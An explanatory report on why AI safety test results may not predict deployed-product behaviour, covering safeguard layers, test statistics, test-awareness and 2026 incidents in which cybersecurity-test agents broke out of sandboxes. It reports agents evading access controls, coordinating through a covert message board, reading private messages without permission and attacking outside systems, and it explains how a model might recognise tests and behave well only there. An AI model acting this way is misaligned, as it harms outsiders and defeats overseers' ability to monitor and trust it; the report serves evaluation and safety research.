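# How AI Safety Tests Differ from Deployed Products, and How Developers' Claims Can Be Checked

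## What a safety test runs and what a customer receives

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do dangerous things, whether it tends to misbehave, or whether the protections around it work. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and so do some governments and independent laboratories. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publish many of the results in a *system card*, a long document released with each major model. The results often describe a different version of the model from the one customers use, although readers naturally assume they describe the product. The tested version may have its filters off, lack an internet connection, or lack the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators usually have good reasons for these changes, but the changes affect what the results mean for a customer.

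A model on its own only turns text into more text. A company adds instructions, software, tools and checks, and the whole bundle is the *deployed product*. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a bare language model to examining an engine, and testing an *agent* (a model that acts in steps and uses tools) to judging a whole car under various driving conditions. The comparison is apt, but AI companies sell the same model in several products at once. A *configuration* is one combination of a model and its surroundings, in a test or in a product.

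### The layers around a model

Every configuration starts from a particular version of the model. Developers save many versions during training, and outside testers sometimes get one from shortly before release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, had three days with a "near-final" version of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model. Customers may not always get the model named in the product. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) recounts that in July 2026 a filter in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was sending the hardest tasks to a different model, Opus 4.8.

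*Safety training* teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and stay within the limits its developer sets. Its effects are part of the model itself, so they are present wherever the model is used. Everything outside the model is an addition that somebody can switch off.

One such addition is the *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model reads before the user's words. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API (the interface that other companies' software uses) with no system prompt. OpenAI reports results with and without one such instruction, a policy on when the model must stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. In office tasks that OpenAI designed to be easy to get wrong, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol caused a harmful unintended outcome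 18.8% of the time without the policy and 8.0% with it, compared with 3.4% and 3.0% for Astra. Sol's rate was therefore more than five times Astra's without the policy but less than three times Astra's with it, and users get the product with the policy by default.

A *harness* is the software that lets a model work in steps, call tools and keep notes. Tools determine what the model can attempt, such as running a command or sending an email, and permissions determine which of those actions are allowed. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, confines the model's commands to a *sandbox*, a walled-off area of the computer. A second model reviews certain commands that would run outside the sandbox, a check OpenAI calls Auto-review. Network access is controlled separately, and OpenAI listed "configurable network access" among the product-level protections of an earlier coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex. Businesses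 need a further restriction, since an agent working for a payroll clerk should see only what the clerk may see. Mohammadi and colleagues observe that research on agents often overlooks this need.

*Classifiers* are separate programs that read a model's inputs, outputs or actions and block those they classify as harmful. For Astra, OpenAI runs fast classifiers that detect conversations about risky biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model that decides whether to block the answer. *Monitoring* happens while the agent works. Astra's monitoring system reads the agent's written reasoning and actions and can pause the conversation when it detects something serious, though OpenAI acknowledges that harm may occur before the pause.

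In the outermost layers, users must approve certain actions, and companies restrict or ban accounts. A product can also behave very differently for customers with different levels of access. OpenAI vets security professionals for a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 92% of test requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration of an attack on a software flaw) with Daybreak Blue access, and 2.4% without it. Anthropic gives the two kinds of access different names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but organisations must apply for Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model", and its *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair described that pair as "two configurations" of one model.

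### What the evaluator wants to find out

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, divide safety tests by what they measure: what a model can do when pushed to its limit, what it tends to do by default, and whether protections hold when the model itself works against them. These are the three main purposes of testing if the third also includes protections against human attackers, and no single configuration serves all three.

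A *capability evaluation* is meant to measure the most a model can do. Good tools and plenty of time help with this, while filters and refusals interfere, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could break into a widely used web browser, it gave the model web access and up to 64 helper agents. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, ran its capability tests of Astra with the product's classifiers off.

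In a *propensity evaluation*, the safety training has to stay because the evaluator wants to know what the model does when it has the choice. The evaluator may still remove outer safeguards, because if a filter stops every bad action early, the test can't show what the model would have done next. Lu (2026) explains in *Safe AI Evaluation* that evaluators relax selected controls to see the behaviour those controls would suppress, and may let a failure continue in a safely contained environment to see where it leads. In a product, the same failure should trigger a block.

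A test of safeguards needs them turned on and someone trying to get past them. The four private firms that attacked Astra's safeguards got feedback on which stage had blocked them, which a customer would not get. This feedback made a serious breach easier to find, so the firms' failure to find one is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than the same failure by attackers without it would have been.

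*Pre-mitigation* results come from tests without the safeguards, and *post-mitigation* results come from tests with them. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers need to report both. Good post-mitigation results don't show how dangerous the model would be if someone defeated the safeguards. Low pre-mitigation capability may mean only that the model is too weak to be dangerous yet, and the safeguards may fail on a stronger successor. In their demonstration, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The researchers had no pre-mitigation versions to test, so they used questions mild enough not to set off the filters. Their reasoning still applies, although those models are old now.

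The term "pre-mitigation" is ambiguous, however, because safety training is itself a mitigation. A safety-trained model still refuses harmful requests when its classifiers are removed. A *helpful-only* model lacks the safety training as well and tries to do whatever the user wants. Anthropic tested a helpful-only version and a fully trained version of Opus 5 to see whether the model could run an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version was far from able to run one by itself, and the fully trained version refused.

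Whether a model crosses a danger threshold can depend on which kind of model the evaluators run. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions on the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% warning mark that OpenAI took from experts, but it refused many of the questions. Counting every refusal as correct gives an upper bound of 90%. SecureBio excludes refused questions from its own scores, and its method would give Astra about 86%.

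Running a helpful-only model removes this guesswork, but that model is not quite the same as the one customers receive. On a test of predicting how a protein behaves, OpenAI's helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and ordinary Astra scored 0.40. On a test about viruses entering cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and ordinary Astra scored 0.42. Gaps this small may be noise, but they are a reason not to assume the helpful-only score is the maximum.

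### Five settings compared

The table below shows Astra in five settings, based on OpenAI's system card. "Not stated" means that the system card gives no detail. For internal use, the table adds two entries from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which lists the protections around Anthropic staff's use of the company's models. ExploitGym is a set of 869 challenges in turning known software flaws into working attacks. The restriction tests check whether a model respects a denied command, a warning or an unspoken limit.

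| Layer | Capability test | Propensity test | Consumer chatbot (ChatGPT) | Coding agent (Codex) | Developer's internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Pre-release versions in SecureBio's tests | Near-final version in Apollo's tests | Released Astra | Released Astra | Astra models, including before release |
| Safety training | Absent in helpful-only runs | Present | Present; stricter setting for high-risk accounts | Present; stricter setting for high-risk accounts | Not stated |
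| System prompt | Not stated | Standard product prompt left out of deception tests | Standard prompt; wording not stated | Codex prompt; wording not stated | Codex prompt; wording not stated |
| Harness | Codex, with up to 64 helper agents, in the browser test | Not stated for most tests | Not stated | Codex | Codex for coding work |
| Tools | Source code, debuggers, other research tools | Email, messaging, browsing and sales apps in the office tests | Includes connected plugins | Commands and code | Company code and connected services |
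| Permissions | Not stated | Planted barriers, such as denied commands | Depend partly on the services a user connects | Sandbox; Auto-review for certain commands outside it | Restricted at first, then broader |
| Network access | Off in ExploitGym; on in the browser test | Simulated in some tests | Not stated | Configurable in GPT-5.2-Codex; not stated for Astra | Isolation for higher-risk research work |
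| Classifiers | Off in SecureBio's capability tests | Off in the restriction tests | On | On | Not stated by OpenAI; Anthropic lists blocking classifiers |
| Monitoring | Covers OpenAI's own tool-using runs | Covers OpenAI's own tool-using runs | Covers tool use; can pause a conversation | Covers tool use; can pause a conversation | Covers all tool use; alerts staff who can stop the work |
| Human approval | Experts supervise the browser test for safety only | Office tests run with and without the approval policy | Policy requires it for some actions | Policy requires it for some actions | Not stated by OpenAI; Anthropic lists reviews of code changes |
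| Account enforcement | Does not apply | Does not apply | Limits, suspensions and bans | Limits, suspensions and bans | Access controls on the model files |

Test conditions vary within the test columns. OpenAI switched the network off for one cybersecurity test and on for another, so "Astra's cyber results" come from at least two configurations. Safety controls also vary within the product columns. OpenAI does not apply its misalignment monitor to Astra in Chat Completions, one of its programming interfaces, and gives as its reason that the model cannot reason and use tools there at the same time. For some requests through a second interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause anything. Lu's description of production as the setting where safety controls "remain fully active" is therefore a fair statement of the aim, but it does not hold for every interface.

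### One bug, two places

Suppose an engineer wants to know why a program sends every notification twice. In a sealed test container, the AI agent gets a copy of the code and some automatic checks, but no network access. It may be allowed to do anything inside the container, because nothing there needs protecting. It reads the code, finds the instruction that runs twice, fixes it and passes the checks, and the evaluator records a success.

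Now the engineer gives the same job to a commercial coding agent on a work computer. The program is live, and its settings contain a token that gives access to the company's chat system. The agent could trace the duplicates by taking the token and reading the messages. When OpenAI replayed a similar request from its own staff, using another model to simulate the live tools, Astra extracted the token and used it to read Slack messages without asking. The monitor flagged only 34 of 54,218 replayed tasks as this serious. The sealed container could not have produced such a case because it held no token.

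The commercial agent also has safeguards that the test container lacks. If the agent has to leave the sandbox to reach the settings, Auto-review may refuse the command. The approval policy may prompt the model to ask first. If neither stops the agent, the monitor may detect the borrowed token and pause the session, perhaps after the agent has read the messages. Much depends on how the engineer set up the permissions, which no test result shows.

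### Errors in both directions

A test with safeguards removed can make a product look more dangerous than it is. In one test, OpenAI left its cyber safeguards off, deliberately chose the hardest hacking problems, and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of cases. OpenAI warns that this figure does not describe normal use. In another test, Sol ran into a warning or an access error and looked for a way around it 64% of the time. OpenAI says many of its product controls "would plausibly stop" this, but the card has no figure for the same test with the controls on, so a reader cannot tell how much of the 64% would remain. OpenAI makes a similar argument about July 2026, when its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. In *path to astra*, it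 says it believes, based on later testing, that the production safeguards of the time would have prevented the incident.

Capability scores can also exceed what a customer could get. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points to headline results that depend on large computing budgets or on configurations unavailable through public interfaces. Safeguards can lower performance too. paddo reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

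Other features of a test cause the opposite error, making a model look less capable or less dangerous than it is. OpenAI calls its capability results a "lower bound". In the browser test, for example, Astra needed 29 hours for its first working attack, on a copy of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. With a time limit of one day, the evaluators would have recorded a failure. Testing without internet access can also hide harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access was on, apparently by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against outsiders, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software projects. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did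 so in 2 of 500 runs. An offline test would have revealed none of these actions, because there would have been no outsiders to attack. Some behaviour has no test yet. OpenAI noticed internally that Codex agents working for the same user communicate with one another, and says that none of its published measurements capture this.

Testing a model with its safeguards off does not always show the worst case. According to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model that the safeguards hand conversations to. A test of the main model alone would have missed all of them.

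## What must hold for a test result to predict behaviour in use

A developer may run a thousand tests, see no harm, and conclude that the model will do little harm in its products. That conclusion may be right, but it depends on assumptions about how the tests relate to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by an international group of experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between pre-deployment tests and the real world. It judges current methods unreliable for assessing both what models can do and how they tend to behave.

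Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives three conditions for inferring safety in use from a *red-team* test, in which people or programs deliberately try to provoke harm. These are the first three conditions below. The last is separate because some models can recognise tests.

- **Enough data.** There are enough tests that a failure at the rate that matters would probably have turned up.
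- **Representative inputs.** The situations in the tests resemble those in use, in roughly the same proportions.
- **Robustness beyond the tested items.** The model handles the tested requests safely because of some general property, so it will also handle variations on them safely.
- **Same behaviour in both settings.** The model acts alike in tests and in use even when it can tell which is which.

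If test inputs were exactly like real ones, the last condition would hold automatically, because the model could not tell them apart. In practice, evaluators match the features that seem relevant, such as topics and tools, and the model may still distinguish test inputs from real ones by some other feature. Together, the conditions make up *external validity*. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) defines this as whether evidence for a claim still supports it for the people, circumstances, periods and workflows in which the system will operate. The paper is about AI systems that judge people, such as job applicants, but the definition fits safety tests too.

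### The rate of harm in use

How much harm a product does depends on three quantities:

*rate of harm = sum over all situations of (how often the situation arises) × (chance the model attempts harm in it) × (chance the safeguards miss the attempt)*

An "attempt" can be careless or intentional, so an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake counts. The formula gives every harm the same weight, whereas a full risk assessment would also multiply each term by the severity of the harm.

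In an invented example, one session in 1,000 exposes a password to a coding agent, the agent takes the password without permission in 5% of those sessions, and the monitor misses 10% of the thefts. That makes five missed thefts per million sessions. A propensity test that plants a password in every run measures only the 5%. Likewise, the 55.4% rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a planted target is an attempt rate for one situation. Calculating a rate of harm would also require knowing how often that situation arises in use and how often the monitor misses the attack.

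Measuring the factors in separate tests and multiplying the results can give a misleading estimate. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a study of models that anyone can download, uses a similar method. It multiplies how often a model answers dangerous questions by its score on harmless questions, which stand in for dangerous ability. The study acknowledges that the product is only a proxy and would be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

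Multiplying the rate at which a model attempts harm by the rate at which safeguards miss it is riskier, because the two may not be independent. Suppose a model attempts harm 1% of the time in some situation, and the monitor misses 1% of the attacks that engineers wrote to test it. If the two rates are independent, harm gets through once in 10,000 times. But a model that can predict the monitor might attempt harm only when it expects the monitor to miss. Nearly every attempt would then succeed, so at the same 1% attempt rate, harm would get through about once in 100 times.

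A model's misbehaviour and the monitor's failure to catch it can be linked even when the model isn't trying to evade the monitor. A long, confusing session may lead the agent into error and also make its actions harder for the monitor to interpret. A monitor built on the same model may have the same blind spots. If a blocked agent keeps trying in slightly different ways, ten independent tries with a 5% miss rate give it about a 40% chance of getting through at least once. The link can also reduce the risk, as when a clumsy model misbehaves mostly in ways that are easy to catch. The miss rate used in the formula must be the rate for attempts this particular model would make, so testing safeguards on recorded incidents is more informative than testing them on invented attacks.

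### Zero failures in 1,000 tests

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^1,000, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. At any higher rate, the tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. In general, the bound after *n* tests without a failure is about 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*. If people use the product a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures a day.

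The 3,000 is an upper bound. The true number could be zero, but the tests alone can't rule out 2,000. Lowering the bound to one event a day would take about three million clean tests.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but benchmarks often contain families of similar prompts. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, the tests provide only about 29% as much information as the same number of independent tests. By that rough correction, 1,000 tests count as about 290, and the ceiling rises to around 1%, or 10,000 events a day. Expert attacks are an extreme case, because an attacker who sends 100 messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run only one trial.

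Kaur nonetheless defends clean results against critics who consider them nearly worthless. The comparison is between an unsafe model and an acceptable one that fails half as often. If the unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts, a clean run of 520 prompts is 1.4 times as much evidence, on a logarithmic scale, as a single failure. If it fails on 0.1%, the single failure is stronger evidence, and the clean run lowers the odds that the tested model is unsafe by only 23%.

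The number of tests needed depends on the stakes. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator needs 915 tests with no failures if the unsafe model's failure rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Kaur argues that for even rarer harms, developers should look for another kind of evidence instead of building bigger benchmarks.

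In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to predict rare failures across many more queries. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the bad behaviour, even when that probability is tiny, and find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. However, the method can't make up for testing the wrong sort of query.

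### Whether the tests resemble use

Public safety benchmarks don't closely resemble ordinary use. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. On one measure of similarity in wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 when compared with one another and 0.057 when compared with the real queries. Some difference is expected, because the benchmarks imitate attackers and the sample contains mostly ordinary users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody outside the companies can say how well the benchmarks represent attackers.

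A mismatch between tests and use is most misleading when something rare in the tests is common for some users. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data includes hardly any snow, and a customer whose trips are nearly all in snow. The average over the tests may be accurate and still be useless to that customer.

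Srivastava states this as a theorem for evaluators who see only a model's outputs. In the theorem, a trigger appears in a fraction ε of test inputs and a fraction δ of real ones, and its presence raises the model's harm by *L*. An evaluator who draws *m* inputs at random from the test set will, in the worst case, have an expected error of at least (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m* when estimating the average harm in use. For example, if a trigger appears in one test in 10,000 but half of all real uses, and raises harm from 0 to 1, the error can still average at least 0.11 after 1,000 tests, because the evaluator has probably not seen the trigger. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 30,000 tests.

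The theorem covers only evaluators who sample passively, whereas a tester who thinks of snow can choose to drive in it. For testers who choose their own inputs, Srivastava proves only a much smaller minimum error, proportional to ε instead of δ. The exception is a trigger hidden by cryptography, like a password that no feasible search would find. So unless someone has sabotaged the system, the practical difficulty is thinking of the right situation to test.

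Even a test that covers the right topics can miss differences in how requests are worded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get around safety training. If a model refuses "how do I" but answers "how did people", its refusals depend partly on phrasing. Kaur proposes reporting, alongside the usual score, how the model does on kinds of attack that nobody used in developing its defences.

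Lu points out that an agent, unlike ordinary software, may change its strategy during a test to get a better score. A pass can therefore mean that the agent reached the score in a way the evaluator did not intend. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that with a reworded prompt or even one new tool, an evaluator is "effectively testing a different agent". They suggest rewording the prompts without changing their meaning to see whether the results hold.

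### When an unsafe model would also pass

How much a pass should reassure anyone depends on how likely an unsafe model was to fail. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

*odds of unsafe after a pass = odds before × (chance an unsafe model passes ÷ chance a safe model passes)*

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, and a safe model would pass the test 99% of the time. If an unsafe model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass cuts the probability that the model is unsafe from 10% to 2.2%. If an unsafe model would instead recognise the test and behave well, and so pass 98% of the time, a pass cuts the probability only to 9.9%.

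Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help much. If unsafe models pass 98% of the time and safe ones 99%, the probability that a model is unsafe is still 9.1% after ten independent passes. If half of unsafe models recognise tests and then pass exactly as often as safe ones, more testing catches the other half, and the probability levels off at about 5%. Mukundan and colleagues make the general point that when two explanations predict the same observations, more observations of the same kind can't show which is right.

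Kaur compares attack methods in a similar way. Suppose an attack campaign elicits harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. But if a campaign succeeds against 90% of both groups, its failure gives no evidence either way, so a high success rate doesn't show that a test is good. Kaur recommends running each method on a reference model already known to have the dangerous ability, but laboratories seldom report doing this. Even this check can mislead, because the new model may recognise the test when the reference model does not.

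### Regime leakage

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises this problem. A *regime* is the setting the model is in, either evaluation or deployment, and *regime leakage* is any information the model receives about which regime it is in. The cues can be as small as the formatting of a prompt, and weak cues add up over a long session.

The main result limits how far apart behaviour in the two regimes can be. Let *I* be the *mutual information* between the regime and everything the model sees in a session, a measure of how much those observations reduce uncertainty about the regime. Let *B* be the greatest harm a single session can do. Then

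*difference in average harm between test and use ≤ B × √(2I)*

The proof has three steps. The model can act only on what it observes, so its actions can't reveal more than its observations do about whether it is being tested or in use. If its actions reveal little about this, their distribution must be nearly the same in testing and in use. The average harm must then be nearly the same too.

For the formula to guarantee a difference of no more than a tenth of *B*, *I* must be at most 0.005 (in natural-logarithm units). At that level, even a perfect detector shown equal numbers of tests and real sessions could identify at most 55% of them correctly. When the model can always tell them apart, *I* is 0.69 and the formula permits a difference greater than *B*, so it sets no effective limit. Researchers now measure how often models recognise tests, but a high rate doesn't prove that a model misbehaves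 in use, because the formula only sets a maximum for the difference. The formula's proof also assumes that the same action does the same harm in both settings. Deleting a database in a sandbox does no harm, so testers have to score the deletion as if the database were real.

Santos-Grueiro also tried to reduce the leakage by training. A small classifier learns to guess the regime from the model's internal state, while the model learns to do its task and make the classifier fail. The experiments used two small open models with artificial faults, which were agreeing with a flat-Earther, writing insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and revealing a memorised secret in a privileged context. The training suppressed the faults with no measurable loss of usefulness. In the insecure-code case, though, the classifier could still read the cue after the bad behaviour had stopped, and in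 some runs the behaviour came back as the pressure increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes it harder for a model to learn to behave differently between regimes, but can't guarantee that it won't. The experiments also used simple cues that were known in advance, while the cues in an agent's working environment may be complex and unknown.

### Situations too costly to stage

A better-disguised test would give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but some situations may take too many resources to fake. A capable model that has aims its developers would reject, and that can plan around being tested, can exploit this limit without proof that it is in real use. It can estimate the resources needed to fake its situation, treat the situation as real if they exceed what an evaluator has, and behave well otherwise.

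Some test scenarios obviously take little effort to create. Someone could spend a minute writing a message in which a user claims to have seized a nuclear arsenal and asks whether to threaten the world on the model's behalf. A model working inside an AI company, by contrast, has years of internal messages and research data, and experiments it can run. To fake this setting, an evaluator would have to make every detail consistent, while the model needs only a few mismatches to detect a likely test. Important work tends to require a lot of real information, so the situations with the highest stakes are often the hardest to stage. If a model can detect tests this way, good behaviour in easily staged tests is no assurance of how it will behave in situations that are harder to stage.

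The argument doesn't show that such a model exists or is likely. It also relies on an unproven conjecture about the resources required, and the model would have to be very consistent, since one slip in a test that uses few resources could expose it.

One way to stop a model from telling tests apart from real use is to give it less information. If developers do this only in tests, such as by removing internet access, then having internet access becomes a sign of real use. If they do it in both settings, the model can no longer do the work that made it valuable. Another proposal is to plant errors in real use so that errors no longer reveal a test. However, developers can plant only the errors they think of, and they can't safely corrupt the facts that a task depends on.

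Developers could instead ask the model not to investigate whether it is in a test, and treat any investigation as a warning sign. But doing some tasks properly reveals whether they are tests, so a well-behaved model would trigger the warning too, and a company under commercial pressure might learn to ignore it. *Interpretability*, the study of a model's internal workings, might directly detect the model's reasoning about whether it is being tested. If interpretability became reliable enough for that, researchers could use it to look for the model's bad aims directly.

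Testing on real work is more promising. An AI company that wants to know whether a model would sabotage its research can test it on the company's own projects, using data that an outsider would have to invent. Parts of the test must still be staged, because the model's actions must not have real consequences. A model could also misbehave at random, with a small probability each time. With one perfect test for every real use, the first offence is as likely to happen in a test as in use. With *N* tests per use, the odds are *N* to 1 that it happens in a test, but few developers would pay for that many tests.

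Evaluators might also build the scenario as the model explores it, and rewind whenever the model notices a mistake. They could also run the test years later, when convincing fakes are easier to make. A model that suspected such a test might hold back from a real opportunity. One counterargument is that a model trying to seize power could ignore later tests, because nobody would run them if it succeeded at the real opportunity.

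*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* proposes a way to measure how hard it is to tell a test from deployment. Trusted human experts, helped by AI tools, explore a mock test and a mock deployment and try to tell which is which. A classifier trained on records of their sessions tries to do the same. If both fail, that is some evidence that a model of about human-expert ability would fail too. The exercise is expensive, and the paper acknowledges that models may detect cues in text that people miss and use them to decide where to look next.

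A commenter on the proposal raises a harder objection. A patient model needs to misbehave only once, and among a billion real uses it can wait for the one that looks least like a test. No practical number of trials can show how real that one case would look. This seems right for a model that can wait, but the method is still useful for finding out whether ordinary tests look like ordinary work.

### Safety factors

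Engineers often deal with uncertainty by leaving a margin. Reid and colleagues suggest doing the same with simulations, multiplying the simulated failure rate by a *safety factor* to estimate the rate in use. The factor should be small for a well-validated simulation of a simple environment and larger for a complicated one. With a factor of 10, a failure rate of 0.2% in simulation gives an estimate of 2% in use.

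Multiplying the observed failure rate by 10 gives zero when the tests find no failures, so an evaluator can multiply the upper bound on the rate instead. After 1,000 tests without a failure, that bound is 0.3%, and a factor of 10 raises it to 3%, or up to 30,000 failures a day at a million daily uses. Reid and colleagues give no rule for choosing the factor, and no fixed factor can account for a model that behaves well in every test but badly in use.

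A gradual release can provide some evidence for the factor. Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simulation to a sealed but realistic environment, then to a small pilot, and then to full release with monitoring. If the pilot produces four times as many failures as the sealed environment, developers have at least one measurement of the factor for that step. Reid and colleagues add that pilots often have more human supervision than the final product, which can hide problems.

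The danger thresholds themselves can also include a margin. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests, for example, setting the threshold halfway to the level of a human expert, and running more tests whenever the range of statistical uncertainty overlaps it. In Europe, a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, already includes a margin. Signatories must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that somebody might get around. The margin must be "appropriate", and the developer must justify its size.

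### Models that keep learning after release

Developers can most easily set a margin for later improvement when the model changes in steps. At present they train a model, freeze it, test it and release it. A chatbot's memory feature only adds old text to the frozen model's input. But developers keep updating their products, which is why *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines an argument that a model is incapable of scheming, calls evaluations "point-in-time evidence". With frozen models, a developer can at least repeat the tests at every update.

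A model capable of *continual learning* would change its own parameters as people used it, so it would not stay the same as the version evaluators tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant of this kind that passes its safety tests and goes on sale. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, and it gets better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most turn out to have legitimate reasons, so it learns to refuse less. It may also learn to be more careful with formal, systematic questions, the kind evaluators ask. After six months, the test results no longer apply to the model, even though nobody has attacked it.

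In January 2026 the initiative wrote that continual learning had not reached frontier models at scale, and that it expected this to be some way off. The responses it lists include limits on how far a model may drift before new tests are required, and a design that keeps safety behaviour in a part of the model that doesn't learn. It considers none of them fully developed. Constant retesting also has a problem, because a model that learns from everything may learn how to pass the tests by taking them.

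The European code requires a new assessment before a deliberate change to a model reaches the market. If a model changes with every conversation, it is unclear when that assessment would be due.

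## The 2026 incidents in cybersecurity tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real computers or real people during a cybersecurity test. Many such tests are *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which a player breaks into a target machine and retrieves a hidden piece of data called the flag. The evaluators had supplied targets, but the agents also attacked other people's systems.

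In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the cases involved different failures, though news coverage tends to treat them as one story. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents, but they broke out. In Anthropic's and Meta's tests, an internet connection was open by mistake, while AISI provided one deliberately.

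### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its ExploitGym test in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. The agents could still install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's own network that could fetch packages from outside. Agents on separate tasks had no approved way to communicate with each other.

OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that the production classifiers were off during the test, which prompted models to pursue advanced attacks. The test also lacked the product's system prompt and Auto-review. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that monitors read agents' written reasoning during much of the company's training and internal coding work, but did not run on these evaluations.

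OpenAI's technical report describes about two months of warning signs. In May, agents in training runs faced tasks that required files they couldn't download. They began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and by 26 May some had used it to get online. An internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity caused a complete Artifactory outage. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

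By the next day, agents had built a new message board and found another route to the internet through a previously unknown flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between 7 and 13 July. Some of them reasoned that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers, read some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and stored data in an outsider's account whose credentials were already public. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were responsible.

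Much of this happened because some tasks looked impossible. ExploitGym included 198 tasks, more than a fifth of the total, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents already had the flag but wrongly believed that the grader OpenAI was using would also check how they had found it, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days.

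Some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. Another paused over doubts about attacking an outside company, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs. A later Anthropic assessment adds a fourth, which the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

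All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag challenges built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. They told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* on this point, because the models had not "escaped" from anything. Claude had its safety training but not the classifiers and misuse monitoring that protect the public versions. There was no live monitoring of the logs to interrupt the runs, which each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

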